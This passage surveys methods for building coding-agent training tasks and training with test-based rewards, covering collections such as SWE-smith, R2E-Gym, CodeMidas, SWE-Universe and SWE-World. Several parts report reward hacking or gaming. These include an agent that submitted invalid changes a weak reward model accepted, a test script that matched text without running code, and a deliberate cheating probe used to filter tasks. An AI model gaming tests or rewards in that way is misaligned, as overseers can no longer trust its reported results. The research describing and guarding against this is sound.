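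The model trained on PR Mirror tasks scored highest on Verified. Those trained on LM Rewrite tasks and syntax-tree edits came close, and the one trained on LM Modify tasks was far behind. LM Modify had produced the most tasks but was the least useful of the four strategies, which explains the 11 in the table. LM Modify and combined bugs make up 56% of the collection but supplied less than 3% of the trajectories for the main model. The total of 50,137 tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much useful training material the collection contains.

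Yang and colleagues had expected PR Mirror to rank first because its tasks most resemble those in SWE-bench. This resemblance is also a reason to be careful with the ranking. They judged training tasks by the resulting score on SWE-bench Verified, so a task could do well because it teaches general skill or because it resembles the test, and a single benchmark cannot distinguish the two.

Another experiment varied the description of the problem. The researchers took 600 PR Mirror tasks that had a real issue and prepared four versions of each description: the original issue, an issue written by a model, a fixed template with details filled in, and the source code of a failing test with its output. They trained on 259 successful trajectories for each version. The model-written issues worked about as well as the originals. With templates, the teacher solved fewer tasks and worked more uniformly,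 taking 379 distinct actions across its trajectories, compared with 550 for the model-written issues.

Showing the teacher a failing test helped it solve 390 tasks instead of 319, but the student learned less from those solutions. A careful agent usually starts by writing a short script to reproduce the bug. A teacher that already has a failing test can skip this step, and the student learned to skip it too. On the 500 tasks in Verified, which come without a failing test, the student tried to reproduce the bug only 127 times, compared with 379 for the student trained on model-written issues.

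The difficulty of the training tasks had little effect on the students' scores. To measure difficulty, the researchers trained a model on developers' estimates of how long tasks would take, which OpenAI had collected while making Verified. Claude 3.7 solved 58.6% of the tasks that this model rated easy and 17.0% of those it rated hard. The researchers then trained a student on each of four sets of 500 successful trajectories, ordered from easiest to hardest, and the students scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% on Verified. Hard tasks took more attempts per successful trajectory because the teacher failed more often, and they brought no clear benefit in this experiment.

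The variety of repositories mattered more. The researchers drew 700 trajectories each time from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, and the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories. A model trained on a single repository got better at benchmark tasks from that repository but slightly worse at tasks from others.

The original SWE-smith worked only on Python, because its code for finding functions and editing syntax trees depended on a Python library. The team later extended it to other languages. By March 2026, SWE-bench's *SWE-smith* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had about 51,000 tasks in Python and between 5,000 and 8,200 in each of Go, Rust, C++, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. SWE-smith is the largest software engineering collection, with 83,519 tasks, in *Scaling Agentic RL*, a catalogue of training environments by the AI company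 Prime Intellect.

### Starting from commits or from source code alone

SWE-smith still depends on the tests a project already has, and its yield tends to be lower in projects with few of them. Two other generators have a model write tests. R2E-Gym, from the same month as SWE-smith, starts from commits, the individual changes saved in a repository's history. CodeMidas, from September 2026, needs only the source code. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a way to make tasks from any part of a program, even if no one has reported a bug in it, changed it or tested it.

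| Collection | Starting point | Problem statement | Tests that decide the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | A pull request linked to an issue | The user's issue | The developers' tests for the fix |
| SWE-smith | One working version of a project | Usually a model's text | The project's existing tests |
| R2E-Gym | A commit | A model's text | The developers' tests, or a model's if there are none |
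| CodeMidas | Source code | A model's text | A model's tests, based on running the original code |

A repository has many more commits than pull requests with a linked issue. For *R2E-Gym*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and the Australian National University looked for small, self-contained commits that edit at most five files and 100 lines outside the tests, and used a model to discard uninteresting ones. Installation remained laborious because a script had to try one combination of dependencies after another until the project worked, and people still had to help.

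If a commit came with tests, the researchers looked for fail-to-pass tests among them. Otherwise, they showed a model the correct change and had it write some. Seeing the change makes writing tests much easier. They also trained a model to write tests without seeing the change, to help choose among several attempts at a task. Many of that model's tests either passed on the faulty code or failed on the correct fix.

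A model wrote the problem statement by back-translation, working backwards from an answer to a question that fits it. The model received the commit message, the change, the tests, and the test results from before and after the change, and wrote an issue as if a user had run into the bug. Without the test results, models tended to write vague summaries of the change.

The method sometimes produces issues that reveal the solution. One published example concerns Pillow, a Python image library that can shrink a JPEG image more efficiently if it calls the function `draft()` before `load()`. The generated issue is supposed to describe only the symptoms, but its title gives the cause, which is that calling `load()` before `draft()` makes `draft()` fail. This leaves an agent little to diagnose.

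This procedure produced 8,135 tasks. Removing those from SWE-bench's own repositories left 4,578, from 10 projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 2,048 of them at least once, producing 3,321 successful trajectories. Trained on these, the 32-billion-weight Qwen-2.5-Coder reached 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The 14-billion-weight version stopped improving after about 800 trajectories, while the larger one was still improving slowly at 3,200. R2E-Gym's tasks were later also used for reinforcement learning, to train an agent called DeepSWE-Preview.

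R2E-Gym also compared artificial tasks with real ones. A model trained on 400 trajectories from tasks with real issues scored 28.0% on Verified, and one trained on 400 from artificial tasks scored 27.8%. Together with the SWE-smith experiment on issue texts, this is good evidence that a model can replace the person who writes the issue. It is weaker evidence about artificial bugs, because human developers wrote all of R2E-Gym's underlying code changes.

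### CodeMidas

Ye and colleagues, at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi and three universities, remove working code instead of inserting a bug. An agent explores a project and picks a feature that a user can call from outside and whose results a test can observe. It deletes the core of that feature, tidies up the remaining code, and writes a specification of what the missing part should do. The agent being trained has to rebuild the feature. The median reference solution is 142 lines long, and two-thirds of the solutions involve more than one file, so these tasks are closer to development than to bug fixing.

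To write the tests, another agent runs the original code on many inputs and records what happens. This gives it correct expected results without human help. But the original program also does many things that the specification doesn't ask for, such as wording an error message in a certain way. A test that required such details would reject correct solutions, as the scikit-learn test that OpenAI had found in SWE-bench did. An agent therefore reviews every check and loosens any that the specification doesn't support. If a check depends on a private part of the original code and has no substitute, the whole task is discarded.

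The tests remain outside the environment until the agent has finished. A cleaning step removes compiled files, cached copies and old tests that might reveal the deleted code. The harness then runs the tests in six fresh copies of the environment. They must fail in the two copies that lack the feature and pass in the four that contain the original solution. Repeating the runs also exposes tests with unstable results.

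Three more filters use agents that attempt the tasks. In the first, an agent tries to cheat by searching the environment for leftovers of the solution. In the second, an agent makes four honest attempts, and a reviewing agent compares its own judgement of each attempt with the test result. Ye and colleagues discard the task if the tests passed a wrong solution or failed a right one. In the third, a strong model tries each task several times, and only tasks with both successes and failures remain. A task that always gives the same result may be too easy, too hard or broken.

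The final collection has 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages. It is much smaller than SWE-smith but covers about 25 times as many projects. Each task requires many more model runs, so it presumably costs far more than 14 cents.

Ye and colleagues used the tasks for reinforcement learning, with the test result as the reward. They trained Xiaomi's own model, MiMo-V2.5, and tested it on five benchmarks that share no tasks with the training set:

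| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, by the company Datacurve | Changes to existing projects | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ProgramBench | Building whole programs | 4.5% | 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Command-line work | 63.7% | 72.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to existing projects | | Higher |
| RepoZero | Translating C programs into Rust | | Higher |

Datacurve's DeepSWE is unrelated to the agent DeepSWE-Preview. The ProgramBench figures are the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests, a more lenient standard than SWE-bench's. These results partly resolve the doubt about SWE-smith's experiments. Few of the gains can come from copying the format of one benchmark, because the training tasks involve adding missing features, while the evaluation tasks range from repairs to translation.

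Late in training, the model also read or searched the code more before its first edit, about 40 times compared with 27 early on, and it ran a wider range of checks on its finished work. When Ye and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks succeeded 4.2 percentage points more often. This is only a correlation, but it fits the SWE-smith finding that student models do worse when they stop reproducing bugs.

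To measure the filters' effect, Ye and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of 1,000 and 3,000 filtered tasks, and on about 8,000 tasks that had not gone through the cleaning, the repeated test runs or the agent-based filters. On Datacurve's DeepSWE, the 1,000 filtered tasks raised the score from 10.0% to 17.6%, about two-thirds of the gain from the full set. The 3,000 tasks raised it to 19.1%. The 8,000 unfiltered tasks raised it to about 17.1%, slightly less than the 1,000 filtered ones did. On SWE-bench Pro, however, the full filtered set beat the unfiltered one by just 0.6 points, so the value of the filters depends a good deal on the test.

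## Reinforcement learning with test results as the reward

Rejection sampling fine-tuning uses test results only to choose which trajectories to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), testing and training alternate, so each new batch of attempts comes from a model that has learned from the previous batch. RL also learns from failed attempts, by making the actions in them less probable.

The reward R(τ) for a trajectory τ is SWE-bench's own marking rule, 1 if the change passes every required test and 0 otherwise.

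Golubev and colleagues applied both methods to the same model and the same pool of tasks. After imitating its own successes, Qwen2.5-72B resolved 20.5% of Verified. RL raised this to 35.7%, and then to 39.0% after a second stage that allowed longer attempts. The share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts also rose during RL, from 43.0% to 58.4%, so the model did more than learn to repeat its occasional successes reliably. However, RL also used more compute, since it ran for over 100 rounds of fresh attempts and the imitation stage used only one.

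### Comparing attempts at the same task

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy task almost any attempt earns it, while on a hard task it may mark a rare good idea. Proximal policy optimization, the standard algorithm, deals with this by training a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the group's average. If the rewards are r_1, …, r_G, attempt i has the advantage

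A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose a model attempts the Django username task eight times and passes twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are:

- for each pass: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- for each failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The training program then adjusts the weights to raise

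Σ A_i log π_θ(a_t | h_t),

where the sum runs over all the actions in all eight attempts. Imitation of successful trajectories is the special case in which every pass has a weight of 1 and every failure a weight of 0.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. For each token, it computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the new weights and its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. It then replaces the term for that token with

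min(ρ A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i),

where clip cuts off any value of ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, a token in a successful attempt stops contributing once it has become 20% more probable. The original version also subtracts a penalty, known as the KL penalty, when the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. If an agent searches the wrong folder ten times and then fixes the bug, training makes the ten useless searches more likely too. Such errors should tend to cancel out over many attempts, but needing so many attempts makes learning slow. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-TRACE* that an attempt may take hundreds of steps and yield only a single pass or fail at the end.

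### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight fail. The model learns nothing from such a group, although running it takes as much compute as any other.

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 90% for a task that the model solves a quarter of the time, but only 15% for one that it solves 2% of the time. Builders therefore test how hard their tasks are for a particular model before training it on them.

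*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how few tasks may remain after filtering. Researchers from the Chinese company Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong started with 36,884 tasks and removed those that were unsuitable or didn't run reliably, which left 21,681. A model then attempted each of these four times, and the researchers kept only the 2,699 that it solved one, two or three times. Before this screening, the model never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%.

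To test whether screening mattered, Du and colleagues trained one model on 951 screened tasks and another on 951 tasks drawn at random from the unscreened pool. The first model averaged 67.1% on Verified after the early part of training, while the second model's score ended where it had started.

A screened collection also becomes less useful as the model improves. In one of Du and colleagues' training runs, the share of groups with identical results rose from 44.7% to 51.4% because the model had begun to solve more of the tasks on every attempt. To address this problem, Golubev and colleagues removed the tasks that the model already solved about two-thirds of the time, and those it had never solved, between their two stages. DeepSeek adjusts the tasks instead. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several agents attempt each new coding task, and a repair agent changes any checks that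 prove too easy or too hard.

Task difficulty mattered much less in SWE-smith's imitation experiments, where every training example was a successful attempt, than it does in RL, where it determines whether a group of attempts provides any training signal.

### DeepSWE-Preview

In July 2025, the Agentica project at the University of California, Berkeley, and the cloud company Together AI released DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent trained with RL alone. They started from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba that reasons in writing before it acts, and gave it no examples from a stronger model. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes the training, and the two groups published the tasks, code and training logs.

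The agent practised on about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, none from the repositories used in Verified. It could run commands, search, edit files and submit its answer. Each of the 200 training steps used 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, for a total of about 102,000 attempts. Training took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

The reward was 1 if the change passed a selected sample of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. This limit is shorter than SWE-bench's 30 minutes, which speeds up training but means a correct fix can score 0 if the tests are slow. Because only a sample of the tests is run, a change can also score 1 despite breaking something that the other tests would have caught.

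The resolve rate on Verified rose from 23% to 42.2% with one attempt per task, averaged over 16 runs. At least one of 16 attempts succeeded on 71.0% of the tasks. To choose among the attempts, the developers combined a trained verifier with tests written by another model. This system resolved 59.0% of the tasks, a record for openly available models, and 57.9% when it chose from only eight attempts. The single-attempt score was lower than the 46.6% of Devstral-Small, a smaller open model.

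R2E-Gym's 32-billion-weight model had reached 34.4% by imitating Claude on tasks from the same collection. The RL-trained model scored higher, but the starting models differed too much for a fair comparison of the two methods. Qwen3-32B resolved 23% before any of this training, while the older Qwen-2.5-Coder that R2E-Gym used resolved 7%.

DeepSWE-Preview's developers changed GRPO in seven ways, mostly by borrowing from other recent work. The table lists the changes and the reasons for them.

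| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Raise the upper limit on ρ | Encourages the model to keep trying new actions |
| Drop the KL penalty | Lets the model move further from its starting point |
| Don't divide by the standard deviation | Avoids extra weight for groups with nearly uniform results |
| Divide by a fixed maximum length | Removes a bias that makes wrong answers longer |
| Compare each attempt with the average of the other seven | Makes the updates less noisy |
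| Drop the usual bonus for random behaviour | The bonus made the model ever more random until training collapsed |
| Ignore attempts that run out of time, steps or context | Rewards only work that the agent chose to submit |

When nearly all the attempts have the same result, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A group's total influence on training is the sum of the sizes of its eight advantages. A group with one pass has 66% of the influence of a group with four passes when the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, compared with 44% when they are not.

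Together AI's published comparisons give little evidence about the individual changes. The comparison between the original GRPO and a modified version tested three of the changes together, on FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid.

Researchers also disagree about the last change in the table, ignoring attempts that run out of steps. An agent sometimes fixes the bug early, then edits unrelated files until it reaches the limit, and still passes the tests. Together AI reported that, in a test on a smaller model, ignoring such attempts prevented or delayed a collapse in training. Golubev and colleagues warned against the practice because many overlong attempts are repetitive loops, which can become more common if the model is never penalized for them. Du and colleagues excluded attempts only when the environment or another part of the system failed.

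The DeepSWE-Preview team first trained Qwen3-32B to imitate Claude and then applied RL, but saw no improvement after 100 rounds. They also tried RL on tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith and gained little, often because every attempt at a task failed. Those tasks may still suit a stronger model.

The developers also published examples of habits the agent picked up without being shown. It considered unusual inputs after fixing a bug and looked for existing tests to run before submitting. It wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning when locating a bug, but only 100 to 200 for a simple step such as a search. The developers selected these examples, so they don't show how often the agent behaved this way.

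### SWE-RL and rewards without tests

A group led from Meta had published a different approach five months earlier. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, ran no tests during training and rewarded the model for writing a change that resembled the human one:

R(τ) = −1 if the answer has the wrong format, and otherwise the similarity between the model's patch and the gold patch.

A standard Python function computes the similarity, a number from 0 to 1, by matching stretches of text. This doesn't require installing anything or running the repositories' code, so Wei and colleagues could draw on 4.6 million repositories and about 11 million pull requests, from which they selected bug fixes with a linked issue. SWE-Gym, which needed working environments, had 11 repositories.

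The similarity reward is also more informative. Two failed attempts would both score 0 under SWE-bench's rule, but with this reward the one closer to the human fix scores higher, so the model can still learn from a group of failures. Wei and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training another model with a reward of 1 for exactly matching the human fix and 0 for anything else. Its average reward stayed near zero, because there are too many ways to write a fix, and it ended up worse at repairs than the model trained on similarity.

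But textual similarity is a poor guide to whether code works. In the Django task, both recorded agents wrote `\A` where the gold patch has `^`. When the Python function compares only the patterns, it scores the agents' correct alternative 0.88 and the original, buggy pattern 0.87. SWE-RL compares whole patches, so its actual rewards would differ, but it has the same weakness. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their reward may discourage solutions that differ from the human one.

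Their model also wrote its patch in a single step, without running commands or getting feedback. It started from Llama 3.3, Meta's open model with 70 billion weights. Given the right files and one attempt, the original Llama resolved 5.4% of Verified, a version trained by imitation resolved 29.6%, and the RL version resolved 34.8%. Much of the improvement over the original came from formatting, since only 12.2% of its answers were in a valid format, compared with 95.6% after RL.

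The system reached its headline result of 41.0% by generating 500 patches for each issue and choosing one with the help of tests that the model wrote, so the result is not comparable with the single-attempt scores of agents. With 20 patches per issue, it reached 33.6%.

Other developers still run the tests but allow failed attempts to receive some reward. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that gives some credit for passing any subset of the tests. This rule must be applied carefully to SWE-bench's format, because an agent that changes nothing already passes 51 of the 52 tests in the median task. Han and colleagues instead have a model judge the agent's intermediate steps against a list of criteria, which gives more frequent feedback but makes the reward depend on that model's judgement.

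### Slow attempts and thousands of containers

RL on mathematics problems needs only a model and a way to check its answers. On software tasks, each attempt also needs its own running copy of a project, usually in a container, which is an isolated environment started from a Docker image. Each training step for DeepSWE-Preview needed 512 containers. Other experiments were running at the same time, and the thousands of containers crashed Docker. DeepSWE-Preview's developers switched to Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers over many machines, and stored the images on each machine's own disks.

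Running the agents takes most of the time. Du and colleagues measured 3,699 attempts, which took about 15 minutes on average. The agent's own work accounted for 91% of that time. The tests took 36 seconds on average, but in the slowest 1% of cases they took more than 15 minutes. Attempts also grew longer as the model learned. In one run, the average number of turns rose from 47 to 83.

If the training program waits for a whole batch to finish, a few slow attempts hold up all the others. Many systems therefore start new attempts while earlier ones are still running. Du and colleagues completed seven training steps in 7.5 hours this way, compared with three steps when they waited for each batch, although faster chips accounted for part of the difference. Adjusting for the chips, they estimated about 1.0 hour per step instead of 1.9. However, some attempts then come from a slightly older version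 of the model than the one in training.

The ratio ρ corrects for the difference between the two versions, but only if the recorded probabilities are right. Golubev and colleagues upgraded the program that ran their model, and the new release excluded unlikely tokens by default. Scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten rounds of training, and recovered once the researchers turned the filter off.

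By 2026, the largest developers had built special systems for this work. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes one that DeepSeek uses for both training and evaluation. A single job may request up to 32,000 isolated environments. One installation of about 160 machines starts about 3 million environments a day and can run over 380,000 at once. A single machine can hold up to 3,200 containers because an agent's environment is mostly idle while the model generates its next action. But the environment's files and running programs must stay in memory meanwhile, so memory is a major constraint.

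### Training in the harness that users have

An agent's behaviour depends on its harness as well as its weights. Early RL systems usually trained the model in a harness built for research. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, instead trained its Composer 2 model in realistic sessions with the same tools and harness its customers use, according to its *Composer 2 technical report* from March 2026.

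Du and colleagues made this possible for existing agent programs without rewriting them. Their system sits between the program and the model and records the exact tokens that the model produces. Agent programs often shorten or rewrite the history of a session, so a record made afterwards could differ from what the model saw. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately in three harnesses, on the same 2,699 tasks, with these results on Verified:

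| Harness | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% |

The figures after RL are each run's highest scores on Verified during training, so they are probably slightly too high. The model's behavior also changed. In OpenHands, it reread a file after editing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%.

Gains in one harness may not carry over to another. Du and colleagues also tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, whose developers report results in Claude Code. In that harness, it scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the model it was built from, but in OpenHands it scored 0.4 points lower. A score on Verified therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and RL can strengthen that dependence. To reduce this dependence, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in several harnesses.

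### A model that makes its own bugs

SWE-smith generates bugs once, and they do not change as the model improves. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one model both to create bugs and to repair them. Yuxiang Wei was the lead author of both this paper and SWE-RL, but only the new method runs tests. It needs only an installed project, not issues or instructions for running the tests.

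In its first role, the model explores the project, works out how to run the tests and breaks some of the code. It also removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. A program then checks that the bug makes tests fail and that each changed file contributes to it. In its second role, the model receives no written issue. It receives the broken project and the reverse of the test changes, which shows what the code should do. The reward for the repair is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

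The reward for the bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s for anything in between

A bug earns a reward of about 0.78 if one in eight repair attempts succeeds, and 0.1 if half do. This steers the model towards bugs that are hard but solvable, which also produce groups of attempts with both successes and failures. Some failed repairs become new tasks, because they leave the project broken in a way that resembles a programmer's own mistake.

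Wei and colleagues used self-play to train a 32-billion-weight model from Meta, which raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than one trained with ordinary RL on the same environments, even though ordinary RL used human-written or human-checked issues and their tests. The self-play tasks contained no issue texts, so the model cannot have improved by copying the style of the benchmark's issues.

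Further experiments showed which parts of the method mattered. When the researchers just asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, and training on them worked worst. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and adding bugs that undo past changes to the project worked best. Training only on repairs, with bugs saved from earlier runs, was worse than training on both creating and repairing bugs. The reward for difficulty hardly helped, since a simpler one that checked only whether the bug was valid did almost as well. This may be because a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy for the model to learn what makes a bug hard.

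## From thousands of tasks to hundreds of thousands

Because RL works only on tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, developers need a far larger pool of tasks than they use. In late 2024, the main obstacle to collecting more real tasks was having to install each project by hand. Language models then took over this work. By early 2026, the largest collection had more than 800,000 tasks.

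### Installation instructions written by a model

Nebius, the cloud company that had tried one general installation script on every task, kept about 6,400 tasks and released them as SWE-bench Extra. In May 2025, it replaced the script with a language model. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting collection of 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories.

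The researchers started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 repositories whose licences allow reuse. Filters much like those of SWE-bench left about 153,400. The researchers then grouped the tasks by project version, so that tasks from versions 1.2.3 and 1.2.7, for example, could share one set of installation instructions. They based the instructions on the newest code in each group, because later changes often fix installation problems.

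The model, Qwen2.5-72B, picked out the files likely to explain how to install the project and used them to write a structured list of commands. It wrote up to three lists per task. If the commands failed, the model read the error log and revised them. Once an installation worked, the system recorded the exact version of every dependency so that others could rebuild the environment later.

This procedure produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories, and about 14% of the 153,400 candidates became tasks. It probably also favours projects with simple dependencies, which was Pan and colleagues' objection to the earlier script.

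OpenAI's developers had checked the tasks in Verified by hand, but 21,336 tasks were too many for that. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the developers' judgements and used it to label every task. On 413 judgements held back for testing, the model was right 79% of the time about whether an issue was clear, 67% about whether the tests were fair, and 81% about whether the task would take over an hour. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 80%, 56% and 76%, so the labels are only a rough guide. Nebius also keeps testing new models on fresh tasks from the same pipeline.

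The researchers had tried an agent that installed projects by running commands and reading their output. It sometimes did better than the written recipes, but it used far more computing power. A year later, the group used such an agent to build more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages for *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026). They also published over 120,000 other tasks with installation instructions.

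### OpenSWE and the price of real tasks

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the job among four agents. The first reads a project's documentation and configuration files. The second writes a Dockerfile, the list of commands from which Docker builds an image. The third writes a script that runs the tests relevant to the issue, and adds new tests where the pull request left gaps. The harness tests this script on the code from before and after the human fix. The fourth agent reads the results, checks that the script runs the tests instead of reporting a fixed answer, and sends any problem back to the agent responsible.

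Much of the speed came from avoiding repeated work. Docker stores an image in layers and, after a change, rebuilds only the changed layer and those above it. Fu and colleagues prepared the bottom layers in advance for each common version of Python, and told the agent to put the dependencies, which it revised most often, near the top. They also kept the finished image when only the test script needed changing, which made those rounds five times faster. A cluster of 64 machines worked through about 572,000 pull requests in roughly two weeks. The result, OpenSWE, has 45,320 Python tasks from about 12,800 repositories, and the researchers published all the Dockerfiles and scripts.

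Building the environments cost $891,000, or almost $20 per task, whereas a SWE-smith task costs only cents in model fees. Generating and selecting solutions cost another $576,000. GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, attempted each task four times, and the researchers kept successful attempts only from tasks it had solved once or twice. They also removed attempts in which the model fetched later code from the repository. This left about 13,000 attempts from roughly 9,000 tasks, so four-fifths of the environments contributed nothing to the training set.

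Fu and colleagues used these trajectories to train two sizes of Qwen2.5, and did the same with trajectories from SWE-rebench. The table shows the results on Verified, with SWE-agent as the agent program.

| Source of training tasks | 32 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

The researchers credit the quality and variety of their environments. But OpenSWE also had more than twice as many usable tasks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of quality from the effect of quantity. The gap was also small for the larger model.

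The scores also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and had not levelled off when training ended. But training went through the data five times, so some later steps reused earlier examples, which makes the trend weaker evidence that collecting more tasks would help.

### SWE-Universe

The largest collection comes from Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They removed very large changes, changes without tests and any overlap with known benchmarks, and gave priority to pull requests linked to an issue. About a million candidates remained, and each went through these steps:

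1. A language model separates the test changes from the fix. SWE-bench did this with a simple rule based on file paths, which works less well across many languages and project layouts.
2. An agent receives the project with the test changes applied. It has a command line and two special tools, one that applies the human fix and one that removes it.
3. The agent installs the project and writes a short script, which must report failure on the buggy code and success on the fixed code. The script can run the developers' tests or new ones that the agent writes.
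4. A language model inspects the script and rejects it if it doesn't actually run the code being tested.
5. The system runs the script on both versions of the code. If it gives a wrong result, the agent learns of the failure and tries again, up to a limit such as 100 turns.

The repeated attempts raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on one set of pull requests. The inspection in step 4 is needed because a worthless script can pass step 5. One rejected script, for a Scala project, used a text-search command to look for code that appeared in the source files only after the human fix, so it distinguished the two versions without running anything. Used as a reward, such a script would fail correct solutions written differently and pass a broken one that happened to contain the expected text. A script that passed the inspection, for a Python font library, built artificial objects and ran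 the faulty code on them.

On a test set of 320 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4 produced scripts that told the two versions apart in 85.6% of cases, but the inspection rejected 32 of those scripts as worthless, which lowered the success rate to 75.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 77.8% after inspection. A small Qwen model that Chen and colleagues had trained on successful builds reached 78.4%, or two more pull requests than Opus, so its main advantage was its lower cost. It did worst on C and C++, where it succeeded in 57.5% of cases, compared with 85.4% for Python.

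In full production, the small model succeeded on 75.9% of the candidates and built 717,122 tasks. The researchers added 90,571 from pull requests that had no linked issue, using each pull request's title and description as the problem statement. The total is 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. A quarter of them are in Python.

These tasks keep the general form of SWE-bench, but a single script reports success or failure in place of separate lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The script only has to distinguish the old code from the fixed code, so it may pass a change that breaks something else. Chen and colleagues also found vague task descriptions, environments that did not match the stated requirements, and tests that did not fit the description. An automatic judge rated the collection's quality as similar to SWE-rebench's, though the judge agreed with human labels only 78.7%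 of the time.

The researchers first used the tasks to train a model by imitation. A large Qwen model attempted the tasks in five agent programs and produced 500,000 successful trajectories, about a thousand times as many as SWE-Gym's 491. The researchers then trained a model with 80 billion weights on both the agent's actions and the output of each command in these trajectories, so that it would also learn how code behaves. Its score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified and from about 31% to over 46% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The larger gain on Multilingual suggests that the variety of languages helped.

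For RL, Chen and colleagues used the script's result as the reward and removed tasks that were too easy or too hard. The smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on Multilingual. They also applied the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Alibaba's flagship model, which then reached 75.3% on Verified. They don't report its score without the new tasks, so this result doesn't show how much the tasks contributed.

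### Smaller environments and simulated ones

At SWE-Gym's average of 2.6 GB per image, 807,693 tasks would need about 2,100 TB of storage. Chen and colleagues reduced this by storing only one copy of the layers that many images share. Sharing whole environments, as SWE-smith does, saves even more. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox*, a collection called SWE-Mirror fits 60,000 tasks from 40 repositories into about 100 GB, or 1.6 MB per task, by not requiring a separate image for each task.

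SWE-MiniSandbox does not use containers. Most Python projects need only a version of Python and some libraries, not a complete copy of an operating system. The system therefore installs the libraries in a folder of about 100 MB and uses standard Linux features to keep the agent's programs from reaching files outside their workspace. This cut the storage for SWE-smith's environments from 295 GB to 13.5 GB and the time to prepare one from about 90 seconds to 24. Models trained this way scored about the same as models trained in containers. But the default installation commands worked for only about 20,000 of SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks, and the researchers left the others out of training.

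*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to install the projects. When the agent opens, searches or edits a file, it works on the real code. When it runs a program or a test, a language model predicts the output. A second model predicts the test report for the finished change and gives the reward of 1 or 0. Both models are given the human fix, which is hidden from the agent. Sun and colleagues could therefore use 16,600 new tasks from 3,763 repositories, including projects that are difficult or impossible to install today. The method still depends indirectly on containers, because the two models were trained on records of real runs in SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench.

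The predictions were good enough to produce trajectories for a model to imitate. A model trained on 5,700 trajectories from the simulated environment resolved 52.2% of Verified, compared with 51.4% for one trained on the same number from real containers, a difference of four tasks. The predictions were less reliable as a replacement for running code. A strong agent's resolve rate fell from 68.4% to 60.2% when it received simulated output instead of real output, and the best reward model agreed with the real tests 77% of the time.

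RL in the simulated environment raised the main 32-billion-weight model's score from 52.0% to 55.0%. But in a run with a weaker reward model, which did not reason in writing before judging, the agent began submitting short, invalid changes after about 20 steps, and the reward model accepted them.

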